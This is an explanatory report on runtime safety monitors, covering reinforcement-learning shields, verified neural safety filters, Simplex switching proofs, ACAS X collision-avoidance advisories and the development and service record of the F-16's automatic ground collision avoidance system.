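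A small version of the car shows how a computer finds it. The road is a row of squares, and d is the number of free squares between the car and the wall. The speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per turn, and the driver can change it by at most one each turn, within that range. The car then moves forward by its new speed, but the road is icy, so a moving car may slide one square further. The rule is G(d ≥ 0), and the opponent decides when the car slides.

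The algorithm starts with every state that does not currently break a rule. It then repeatedly removes each state from which every action could lead to a crash or to a removed state, until no more states can be removed.

1. At speed 2, the driver's best action is to slow to 1, but the car may still cover two squares. States with 0 or 1 free squares are lost. At speed 3, slowing to 2 may carry the car three squares, so states with 0, 1 or 2 free squares are lost.
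2. At speed 3 with 3 or 4 free squares, the driver can slow to 2, but a slide leaves the car at speed 2 with 0 or 1 free squares. Round 1 removed those states, so these go too.
3. At speed 3 with 5 free squares, slowing and sliding leaves 2 free squares at speed 2, which is still in play. Nothing more goes, and the algorithm stops.

| Speed | Free squares, removed in round 1 | Free squares, removed in round 2 | Winning region |
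|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none | none | any number |
| 2 | 0, 1 | none | 2 or more |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 or more |

The winning region corresponds to the viability kernel. The shield permits an action only if every state the action could lead to is in this region. At speed 2 with five free squares, the shield lets the driver slow down or hold speed. Speeding up could leave the car at speed 3 with one free square, so the shield blocks it. With nine free squares, the shield permits all three actions.

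As with the limit on disturbances, planning for ice causes some false vetoes on a dry road, where three free squares are enough at speed 3.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its example is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, with a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Because of the valve rule, the game must track the time since the valve last moved as well as the water level. The resulting game has 602 states, and solving it gives the limits the shield enforces, so nobody has to work them out in advance. For example, the shield forbids opening the valve above level 93, because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second could raise the level by 6, and the tank holds 100.

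Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, after that action, the model allows some sequence of events that would break the rule whatever the agent did. Both proofs assume that the model includes everything the real surroundings can do. If the plant does something the model excludes, the game counts as won from then on and the shield guarantees nothing further. But the model can omit details that don't affect the rule, which keeps many games small enough to solve.

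A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by passing a safe choice and replacing an unsafe one. Acting afterward is a veto in the sense used so far, and gates on the tool calls of AI agents usually work this way. This kind of shield works even with a finished controller that has no information about the shield. The agent can also supply a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

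When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer can either penalize the agent for that action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the reward, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, and even the penalty does not ensure that it will. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however small the chance. On a road where a tyre may burst at any time, it would have no winning region, meaning no state from which it could guarantee safety. Probabilistic shields accept harm up to a stated probability, a change with larger drawbacks than one might expect.

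A popular version, the δ-shield, blocks any action that raises the probability of eventual harm by more than a chosen factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that this rule does not guarantee a limit on the total risk. In the paper's example, an agent can face a 10% risk of harm up to three times, and only the last is unavoidable. A δ-shield that checks each step separately may let the agent take all three, for a total risk of 27.1%.

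Heck and colleagues also prove that no ordinary shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent alone. Suppose an agent arrives at one of two junctions, left or right, with equal probability. Each junction has a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the rule allows harm with probability at most one half. An agent that would choose the harmful action at only one junction, whether left or right, is within the limit, but an agent that would choose it at both exceeds the limit.

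Suppose the agent reaches the left junction and chooses harm. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with an agent that may have been safe. If the shield allows it, it must block harm at the right junction, which interferes with an agent that chooses harm only there. The correct decision therefore depends on what the agent would have done at the right junction, which it never reached.

Designers can give up some safety or some of the agent's freedom. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths the agent did not take. It keeps the agent within the safety limit, but in experiments by Heck and colleagues it allowed only the actions that a classical shield allows. An optimistic shield assumes the best about those paths and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it can let the agent exceed the limit. Their preferred design starts with the pessimistic shield and, between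 runs, adds actions from past runs whenever a calculation shows that the limit still holds. In their tests, this design was safe and gave the agent much more freedom, but it can need a large record of past behaviour.

All this assumes that the probabilities are known. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from data. They compute a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in those ranges, because a shield built on the single best estimates can break the safety limit, as their experiments confirm. The guarantee is that, with a stated confidence, the ranges contain the true probabilities and the chance of breaking the rule stays below a stated limit.

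Their shield also permits every policy that is safe under the worst case. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the shield requires more from the agent. With each action, the agent must also declare how it will divide its remaining "violation budget" among the states that may follow. In the example with two junctions, it would have to split the budget between them or commit all of it to one before knowing which it would reach, and this declaration gives the shield the information it lacked. A program can supply such a declaration at every step, but a pilot probably could not.

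A probabilistic shield allows some harm by design, even when it works. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to cross a slippery grid beside lava. The shielded agents had a few accidents, while the unshielded agent kept having them throughout training, even after it had become reasonably good at the task. The tool builds the model itself, so users don't have to write or inspect it, but the guarantee still depends on that model.

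### When a neural network supplies the safe set

Barrier functions and shields both need a correct safe set, and computing one is the main obstacle to using them on complicated plants. The most general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, assigns each state a safety value, which is the closest the plant will come to failure if the best controller takes over in that state. States with a value of zero or more make up the viability kernel. For the car, if closeness is the distance to the wall, the value is half of h.

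Computers usually calculate this value on a grid. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, even on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend grids for plants with few variables and known equations, and neural networks for larger ones. Reinforcement learning can train such a network from trial runs alone, without the equations. *Safety with Agency* reports that learned filters have handled systems with tens and even hundreds of state variables, far more than any grid can handle.

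A trained network only approximates the safety value, however, and the proof requires the correct value. If the network gives a positive value to a state from which a crash is certain, the filter will let the plant enter that state. Near the boundary, the network may also approve a command that takes the plant out of the safe set, or leave the filter with no permitted command, so neither invariance nor feasibility is proven. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) states that neural safety filters "do not come with any safety guarantees", although they have worked well on complex robots. *FAITH* (2026) describes a filter for plants with many variables and trains a second network to replace the optimisation, since solving it at every update can take too long, but the filter's properties hold only "up to learning errors".

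A learned filter weakens the guarantee because its network makes the decision, whereas the network in Black-Box Simplex only proposes plans for the monitor to check. Researchers have tried to restore some of the guarantee by checking the network after training.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* takes a statistical approach, building on a method by Lin and Bansal that uses conformal prediction, a technique for calibrating a model's outputs against a sample of test cases. The filter treats a state as safe only if its value is above some threshold higher than zero, rather than accepting every state with a value of at least zero. This gives a high probability of staying safe for a fixed time. The guarantee is considerably weaker than the original proof, which covered every state in the safe set and all future time, but it applies to networks too large to verify exactly.

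The other approach is to prove that the network is a control barrier function. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its slope and the plant's dynamics in each one. If the bounds show that the barrier condition holds throughout a region, that region is verified. If they show a violation, the network fails verification. If they are too loose to show either, the program splits the region in two and tries again. The regions have to be smallest where the barrier condition only just holds.

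Vertovec and colleagues verified all six of their test networks completely on an ordinary desktop computer. The quickest took 1.7 seconds, while an older solver needed more than ten minutes for the same network. The hardest had only two layers of 64 neurons but took about 36 minutes and three million regions. The largest, with three layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took under two and a half minutes, and the older solver ran out of time on it. These are real gains, but the networks are tiny by current standards. The computation required still grows with the size of the network and the number of state variables, which makes proofs hardest to obtain for the learned filters that most need them.

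A proof also covers only the equations that the verifier used. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* trains its filter without a model, but its safety certificate applies only if the plant's dynamics are linear. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) verifies a learned safe set for one fixed backup controller. The verifier uses a second neural network to approximate the plant's behavior under that controller, and the proof assumes that this network has no error. An extra margin in the safety condition could absorb the error if someone can establish how large it is.

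## How is the monitor itself verified, and which assumptions remain?

A monitor can fail in four places, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The table shows these places for the car driving toward a wall.

| What to check | In the car | Evidence it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | Full braking keeps h from falling | Proof, which a computer can check |
| Software | The program computes h correctly and acts on it | Proof about the code, and tests |
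| Sensors | The readings of position and speed are right | Measurements, failure statistics, comparison with other sensors |
| Rule | Touching the wall is the harm to prevent | The judgement of people who know the plant, and trials with users |

An error in one row can cause a crash even if the other three are perfect.

### Checking the switching argument by computer

The induction behind the Simplex architecture takes a few lines on paper, but a paper proof can skip a case. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, rebuilt the argument in PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Their version treats the primary controller as a black box and allows for a delay of up to τ seconds between the monitor's checks. Let S be the safety property, M the condition under which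 the monitor leaves the primary controller in charge, and G a condition that the backup controller can rely on when it takes over. An engineer then has three things to prove:

1. **Start.** S holds at the beginning, and so does M or G.
2. **Primary control.** If the monitor finds M true and the primary controller then runs for up to τ seconds, S still holds, and if M has become false, G holds.
3. **Backup control.** From any state where G holds, the backup controller keeps S true for as long as it runs.

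A proof checked in PVS shows that these three statements together imply that the system stays safe, so an engineer with a new drone has to prove only the statements and doesn't have to repeat the induction. Designs that hand control back to the primary controller need a fourth statement, that M holds at the handover.

One of the paper's examples is a drone that must stay more than D metres behind another. Both fly at speeds between Vmin and Vmax, and the backup controller slows the follower to Vmin at a rate A. Slagel and colleagues report that the proof needed an extra requirement, that τ be at most (Vmax − Vmin)/A. They present this as a practical limit on the sensor that they discovered through verification.

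An example suggests a different explanation for the limit on τ. Suppose speeds range from 5 to 15 metres per second, the follower can slow by 2 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks once a second. In the worst case the follower gains 10 metres before the next check and another 25 while braking, so it needs a gap of D + 35. If the switching condition required that gap, no limit on τ would be necessary, because the required gap would grow as the sensor became slower. The condition printed in the paper requires only D + 24, and this gap shrinks as the checks become less frequent, so the limit on τ is needed to keep it from falling below D. Either the paper misprints the condition or the PVS model differs from the one the paper describes. PVS would not catch either mistake, because it checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions, not whether the definitions describe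 a drone accurately.

In another example in the paper, a drone sidesteps an oncoming one. The required gap, D + 2Vmax(τ + √(2D/A)), accounts for the delay as one would expect. It is D plus the distance the two aircraft can close during the delay and the sidestep.

### ACAS X, a proof about advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners. Its version for drones, ACAS Xu, supplied the backup controller in the Black-Box Simplex tests. ACAS X issues advisories, which are requests to the pilot to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed. It has no veto over the pilot, who does the flying.

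ACAS X picks its advisories from a table of scores that an optimisation program computed in advance, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead worked out, for each advisory, a region of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid every near collision, meaning that the other aircraft never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. They proved these regions correct in the theorem prover KeYmaera X before comparing them with the table.

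The regions depend on how quickly the pilot reacts, as a head-on encounter shows. Two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and closing at 800 knots, or 1,350 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. At a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the minimum the model assumes, the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. A pilot who reacted instantly would need the advisory at a distance of 1.3 nautical miles. The model allows five seconds for the pilot to react, which increases the distance to 2.4 nautical miles if the aircraft stays level during that time. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react to an advisory given at 2.4 nautical miles, the aircraft will have climbed about one foot when the other comes within 500 feet.

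The proof therefore assumes, unlike a Simplex proof, that the pilot complies in time and with enough force. It also assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions weaken the guarantee. The 2021 paper on collision avoidance games relaxes the assumption about the other aircraft by letting its pilot make independent decisions, including confused ones.

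The comparison with the table revealed cases where ACAS X gave an advisory outside the region in which that advisory had been proved safe. Some advisories, such as "do not climb", are meant only to keep the situation stable until a later advisory corrects it. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a more lenient region, from which a follow-up advisory can still prevent a near collision. This analysis also revealed unexpected behaviour.

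Such a conflict gives the designers something to investigate but does not prove that a collision would occur, because the regions are sufficient but not necessary for safety. Some conflicts may also be deliberate, since pilots will not accept ACAS X unless it balances safety against interruptions. Agreement with the region is also limited evidence of safety, because the comparison used only the table's sample points and assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions, while the real system interpolates between those points and works from estimates.

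### Two monitors and one set of controls

Suppose the car has a second monitor that prevents braking harder than −0.5, to protect it from a truck close behind. At 1.25 metres from the wall and 1.5 metres per second, the safety filter with k = 1 requires braking at −0.92 or harder, so no command satisfies both monitors. Both may still have correct proofs, because each proof assumes that its own monitor's corrections take effect. Human and automatic advice can conflict in the same way. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control.

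Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such conflicts. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps the monitors separate, and a decision module responds to the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify the monitors one at a time, but an aircraft that pulls up to miss the ground may leave its permitted airspace. The second approach uses a single monitor that applies all the rules. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, for example, handles both ground and mid-air collisions, so it can reject a manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. This approach makes better choices but costs much more and takes much longer to develop. With either approach, designers still have to decide which rule to break when no manoeuvre satisfies them all.

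Separate monitors can also cooperate. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives each component a contract stating what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. If navigation guarantees p, and mission planning guarantees q whenever p holds, the two together guarantee q. Engineers can then prove each contract separately. A central monitor for n components would have to consider 2ⁿ combinations of primary and backup controllers, or 1,024 for ten components.

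The test case is a small rover that must never run out of power. When the battery gets low, the planner sends the rover back to the last charging station it visited. The threshold for "low" depends on navigation's guarantee that the return trip will use no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving the station. Suppose the battery holds 100 units and the rover can use 2 between checks. The planner can let the rover continue if it has spent at most 48 units, because at the next check it will have spent at most 50 and have at least 50 left for the return. If it has spent more than 48, the planner must send it back.

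Only navigation's backup controller meets this guarantee, because the primary controller might choose a longer route home. So when the planner switches to its backup, navigation must switch too. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. Separate monitors around each component would miss the need for it. Contracts can expose a conflict between rules before anyone builds the car, though they can't resolve it. For example, the wall monitor would have to assume that nothing limits the brakes, which the truck monitor could not guarantee.

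### What tests and standards can show

Testing treats the whole system as one object, so it can catch errors that proofs leave out. The difficulty is the amount of testing needed. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, this chance falls to 5% when

T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours.

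Engineers would therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the target. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log that many hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant change to the software would restart the count. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes testing alone as infeasible for self-driving cars.

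A monitor reduces the testing needed to support a very low rate of harm. Suppose the primary controller gives a harmful command less than once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses fewer than one such command in 10,000. If these errors are independent, harm occurs less than once in a billion hours. Supporting the first figure with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a harmful command, and the second takes about 30,000 dangerous situations in which the monitor never fails. Both are conceivable, especially in simulation. But independence is a strong assumption, since fog that causes the controller to make an error may also cause the monitor to miss it. The calculation also shows why Hobbs and colleagues want some confidence in the primary controller. A monitor that misses one harmful command in 10,000 gives poor protection if the controller produces one every minute.

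The standard ASTM F3269 covers such designs in unmanned aircraft. It follows the Simplex architecture and allows for several backup controllers, for example one for each kind of collision. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with the approach of concentrating verification on the backup controller, the monitor and the decision logic, so that a primary controller too complex for existing certification standards can still be used in flight. A second edition allowed for filters that do not work by switching between controllers.

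Conformity shows that a design meets the standard's criteria. It is useful evidence that the developers put their effort into the right parts, but it does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours or show that the designers of a particular drone chose the right rule. Slagel and colleagues describe the ASTM document and a similar one from NASA as guidance for applying the technique properly, and they set aside the many difficulties of using the technique on an industrial scale.

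### Sensors as the weak premise

The proofs assume that the plant's state is known exactly, but the monitor has only sensor measurements of it. If the car's sensor measures 1.25 metres to the wall when the true distance is 1.05, then at 1.5 metres per second the monitor computes h as 0.25 and classifies the car as safe. The true value is −0.15, which means a crash is already certain. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can shrink the safe set to allow for it, as they do for disturbances. An obstacle that the sensor never detects is harder to allow for, because it does not appear in the calculation.

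Self-driving cars usually find obstacles with neural networks, which occasionally miss one. A design called Perception Simplex adds a simpler detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that this detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 10 centimetres, the detector would be certain to find an obstacle 30 centimetres high at 20 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 50 kilometres per hour, ignoring delays. This supports a more modest and more believable guarantee that, below a certain speed, the car will not hit a stationary object above a certain height.

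Perception Simplex issues false vetoes as a result. The monitor's detector cannot locate lanes, so the monitor may make an emergency stop for a car parked in the next lane. The neural network can locate them, but standards for safety-critical software bar a verified monitor from using unverifiable information. Synergistic Simplex allows an exception. The monitor may use an output of the learned system if that output neither feeds into the function that the monitor guards nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies, but an earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and its monitor.

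Bansal and colleagues tested two monitors, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each setup and a fault that hid the obstacle from the neural network. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished the route without a collision in one run with Perception Simplex and in seven with Synergistic Simplex. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run with the network alone, but both monitors always stopped it. In a separate test, the monitor reported the obstacle to the route planner before intervening, and the planner completed the route in 29 of 39 runs.

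This is more useful, but it relies more heavily on the sensors than before. Suppose the network misses a parked car ahead and also places it in the wrong lane. Perception Simplex would brake because it ignores lanes, but Synergistic Simplex might only ease off the throttle. Bansal and colleagues' own formulas show that the risk can be higher when both functions fail. They reply that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, and that a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway. However, their test of independence checks only whether one output feeds into the other. In the experiment, both outputs came from one trained model using the same cameras and lidar, so a common cause could make both wrong. The analysis also assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles stand still.

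Engineers therefore add integrity checks, which detect signs that the monitor's information is unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues mention checks for values outside a reasonable range and for a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal that a component is still running. In Auto GCAS, a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and "pull up" into the ground, so the requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. They also forbid one during aerial refuelling, when a sudden manoeuvre would be dangerous even though the sensors may be working.

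An integrity check that detects a fault usually turns the protection off, so a pilot could lose Auto GCAS just when a failing instrument makes a collision more likely. A range check cannot detect a reading that is wrong but plausible, and such readings have contributed to fatal airliner accidents. A second, independent sensor can reveal the error if its reading differs, though with only two readings the monitor may be unable to determine which is correct.

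### Machine-written proofs and the choice of rule

Proofs used to take a lot of human effort. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the effort behind the ACAS X proof at hundreds of hours, and offers a method that derives part of it automatically. AI has since reduced the effort needed for proofs about software much further. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

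Nobody has to read all those lines of proof to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the model that writes them sometimes produces nonsense. Black-Box Simplex also uses a trusted component to check the output of an untrusted one. Many more engineering teams should now be able to prove properties of code as small as a monitor's.

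EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. This is a narrower guarantee than that the software is correct. A monitor for the car could meet the same standard and still be useless. If a programmer wrote h = −2x + v² instead of −2x − v², the code would run without a fault and approve full throttle all the way to the wall.

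To catch that error, someone has to state what the monitor should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and its assumptions. Wayne (2026), who teaches a language for checking software designs, notes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that engineers cannot verify a property until they have identified it, and that some rules cannot be stated formally at all. He also warns that a correct design does not guarantee correct code.

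For the car, a good specification would require the monitor to pass a command only if h will be at least zero afterwards. AI could probably write both the code and the proof in minutes. But the formula for h assumes that the brakes can deliver a deceleration of 1, and the proof checker would accept the proof even if the car's brakes were worn and could deliver only 0.8.

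## What has automatic ground collision avoidance achieved in fighter aircraft?

Auto GCAS has flown on F-16s since September 2014, so engineers can judge it by its service record as well as its design. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper on the system's development, also includes collisions with water, trees and man-made obstacles in this category. Common causes are blacking out in a hard turn, becoming disoriented and fixating on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a web page from one of the developers, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

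### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

Auto GCAS is a simulation-based Simplex monitor with a pilot as the primary controller. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, and Air Force Magazine describe how it works:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation give the aircraft's position on it.
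2. The software scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment.
4. If that path, with safety buffers, touches the profile, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is going to clear the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

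The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, that it needs little computing power, and that pilots understand it easily. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres. A monitor with several manoeuvres can intervene later, because it can wait until only one would still work.

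Earlier systems judged the danger by height above the ground, while Auto GCAS judges it by time. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an aircraft's wings are already level, its speed stays constant, and it pulls 5 g at once. The height it loses in the pull-up is

(V²/g) × ln((5 − cos γ)/4),

where V is its speed, γ is the angle of its dive and g is the acceleration of gravity. The table compares that loss with the height the aircraft loses in the 1.5 seconds before the pull-up.

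| Dive | Lost in the pull-up (ft) | Lost in the 1.5 s before it (ft) | Total (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° at 300 knots | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| 30° at 450 knots | 590 | 570 | 1,160 |
| 55° at 600 knots | 3,230 | 1,240 | 4,470 |

An aircraft that is 1.5 seconds from its last chance to recover may be 160 feet above the ground or 4,470. A fixed trigger altitude high enough for the steepest dive would rule out low flying, and one low enough to allow low flying would act far too late in a steep dive. Despite this trade-off, Air Force Magazine reports that the F-22 programme kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

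### Why preventing collisions comes last

Hobbs and colleagues give the main requirements for Auto GCAS in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots avoid the ground without help on nearly every flight, so the system should almost always do nothing. A fault that took control at the wrong moment could also destroy an aircraft that was in no danger.

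Automatic ground collision avoidance protects only the pilots who leave it on. The F-16 had already received six warning systems, and Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that they often warned pilots too early. Some pilots ignored the warnings or switched them off. A system that ranked preventing collisions above its other requirements would intervene earlier and annoy more pilots, and it might prevent fewer collisions if they switched it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the order of priority among the requirements was critical to the system's acceptance.

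The first two requirements give the pilot several powers:

- **Interrupt.** The pilot can end an automatic recovery at any time.
- **Switch off.** The pilot can turn the whole system off, which also removes the guarantee.
- **Choose a protection level.** The "norm" mode has buffers large enough for most flying. The "min" mode shrinks them so that the system does not disturb low-level flights, but it protects less well.
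- **Start a recovery.** A disoriented pilot who is still conscious can call for the manoeuvre by hand. Edwards Air Force Base, where much of the testing took place, calls this the Pilot Activated Recovery System.

The same requirements also prevent the system from acting during landing or aerial refuelling, when a supporting subsystem has failed, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Landing is excluded because the aircraft has to approach the ground. The speed and angle-of-attack limits are needed because the wing can produce only so much lift, and that maximum grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft that stalls at 130 knots in level flight needs about 290 knots to pull 5 g, and a hard pull at a lower speed could make it stall. The system must not attempt a recovery that would leave the aircraft uncontrollable,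 and it must alert the pilot when the speed is too low for a recovery.

In each of these conditions, the designers accepted in advance that the monitor would miss some violations. A Simplex proof does not allow such exceptions, because its induction holds only if the backup controller is available in every state of the safe set. Engineers could restore the proof by excluding slow flight from the safe set, but the monitor would then have to stop pilots from slowing down, which would violate the second requirement.

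### The 1.5-second criterion

Engineers had to know how early the system could begin a recovery without interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues count a recovery as nuisance-free if it begins after an aware pilot would have acted to avoid the ground. A flight-test experiment measured when such a pilot would act. Hobbs and colleagues date the experiment to 1995, while Niedober and colleagues date the flights to 1997, after Sweden had joined the programme.

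The pilots flew towards the ground at various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and load factors (a measure of how hard the aircraft is turning or pulling). They started an aggressive recovery by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing of the recovery, their anxiety, and the precision and aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The anxiety rating helped identify runs where the pilot pulled up sooner or later than intended.

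The researchers expressed the results as "time available", which is zero at the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. They set the threshold at 1.5 seconds, so a recovery that starts with less time than that does not count as a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues argue that the threshold should apply to other types of aircraft too. A less agile aircraft has to begin its recovery sooner, but the calculation of the last possible moment already accounts for that.

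The engineers then used the 1.5 seconds as their error budget. Auto GCAS has to act after the pilot would have acted but before the time available runs out, so errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery must together fit within that interval. According to Air Force Magazine, the team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remaining. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* describes the recovery as starting at 1.5 seconds, but the other accounts suggest that this is the earliest acceptable moment, not the usual one.

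An error in mapped terrain height takes less from the aircraft's time margin when the dive is steep and fast. If the map puts the ground 100 feet too low, an aircraft diving at 55 degrees and 600 knots loses 0.12 seconds of its margin, while one diving at 10 degrees and 300 knots loses 1.1 seconds. Accurate terrain data therefore matters most in shallow, slow dives, where the aircraft can be close to the ground and still have time to recover.

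Because false vetoes are difficult to count, engineers can also use this experiment to compare when the system intervenes with when alert pilots acted in the tests. The comparison is imperfect, because the test pilots knew they were diving at the ground and were concentrating on it. A pilot on a low-level mission may deliberately accept a smaller margin, which is one reason for the "min" mode.

### Thirty years of development

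Work on Auto GCAS began in 1984 on an experimental F-16. The first version measured height with a radar altimeter and covered only part of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres. Engineers added the digital terrain map between 1990 and 1992. A version that covered the full range flew in 1998, but the F-16 fleet did not receive the system until 2014.

Part of the delay to Auto GCAS came from doubts about whether good pilots needed it. Interviewees told Koltai and colleagues that combat systems often got funding ahead of safety systems, and that some decision-makers still believed ground collisions removed weak pilots. Supporters therefore presented Auto GCAS as an improvement in combat as well as in safety.

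Better statistics also helped. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, went to the Air Force Research Laboratory for an extensive review of the programme. He told Air Combat Command that the study he received listed accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate a rate. He checked the accident reports and obtained the hours. A business case followed in 2005 and 2006. According to Niedober and colleagues, it found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite numerous warning systems, and that fighters could meet the Pentagon's target for reducing accidents only with an automatic recovery.

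The last research programme ended in 2010. Air Force Magazine counts 103 operational test flights in the programme, and Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. In September 2014, the Air Force began installing the system on newer F-16s, the Block 40 and 50 series, which needed only new software because they had digital flight control computers. Older F-16s had analogue computers, so engineers had to design extra processor cards before they could add any software.

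### Aircraft and pilots saved

Auto GCAS made its first save in November 2014, when it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack. It made a second save over the Mediterranean less than two months later. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions during the last two months of 2014. Retired Lieutenant Colonel Matthew LaCourse became disoriented during an intercept in November and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico, and Captain William Dubois lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East. The pilot in the second save, who had known both men, wrote to thank the developers and said the system might have prevented both accidents.

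That claim is more plausible for the first accident than for the second. Auto GCAS must not activate during landings, so whether it would have protected Dubois depends on how far into the approach he was and whether the system would have treated the aircraft as landing.

The number of saves has risen slowly since then. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave a count in July 2021 and a later one on an undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin in Israel, gave the most recent count at a defence conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

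| Date of count | Who gave it | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Air Force Research Laboratory | 10 | 11 |
| Undated | Air Force Research Laboratory | 11 | 12 |
| Undated | Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 |
| December 2026 | Lockheed Martin's head in Israel | 12 | at least 13 |

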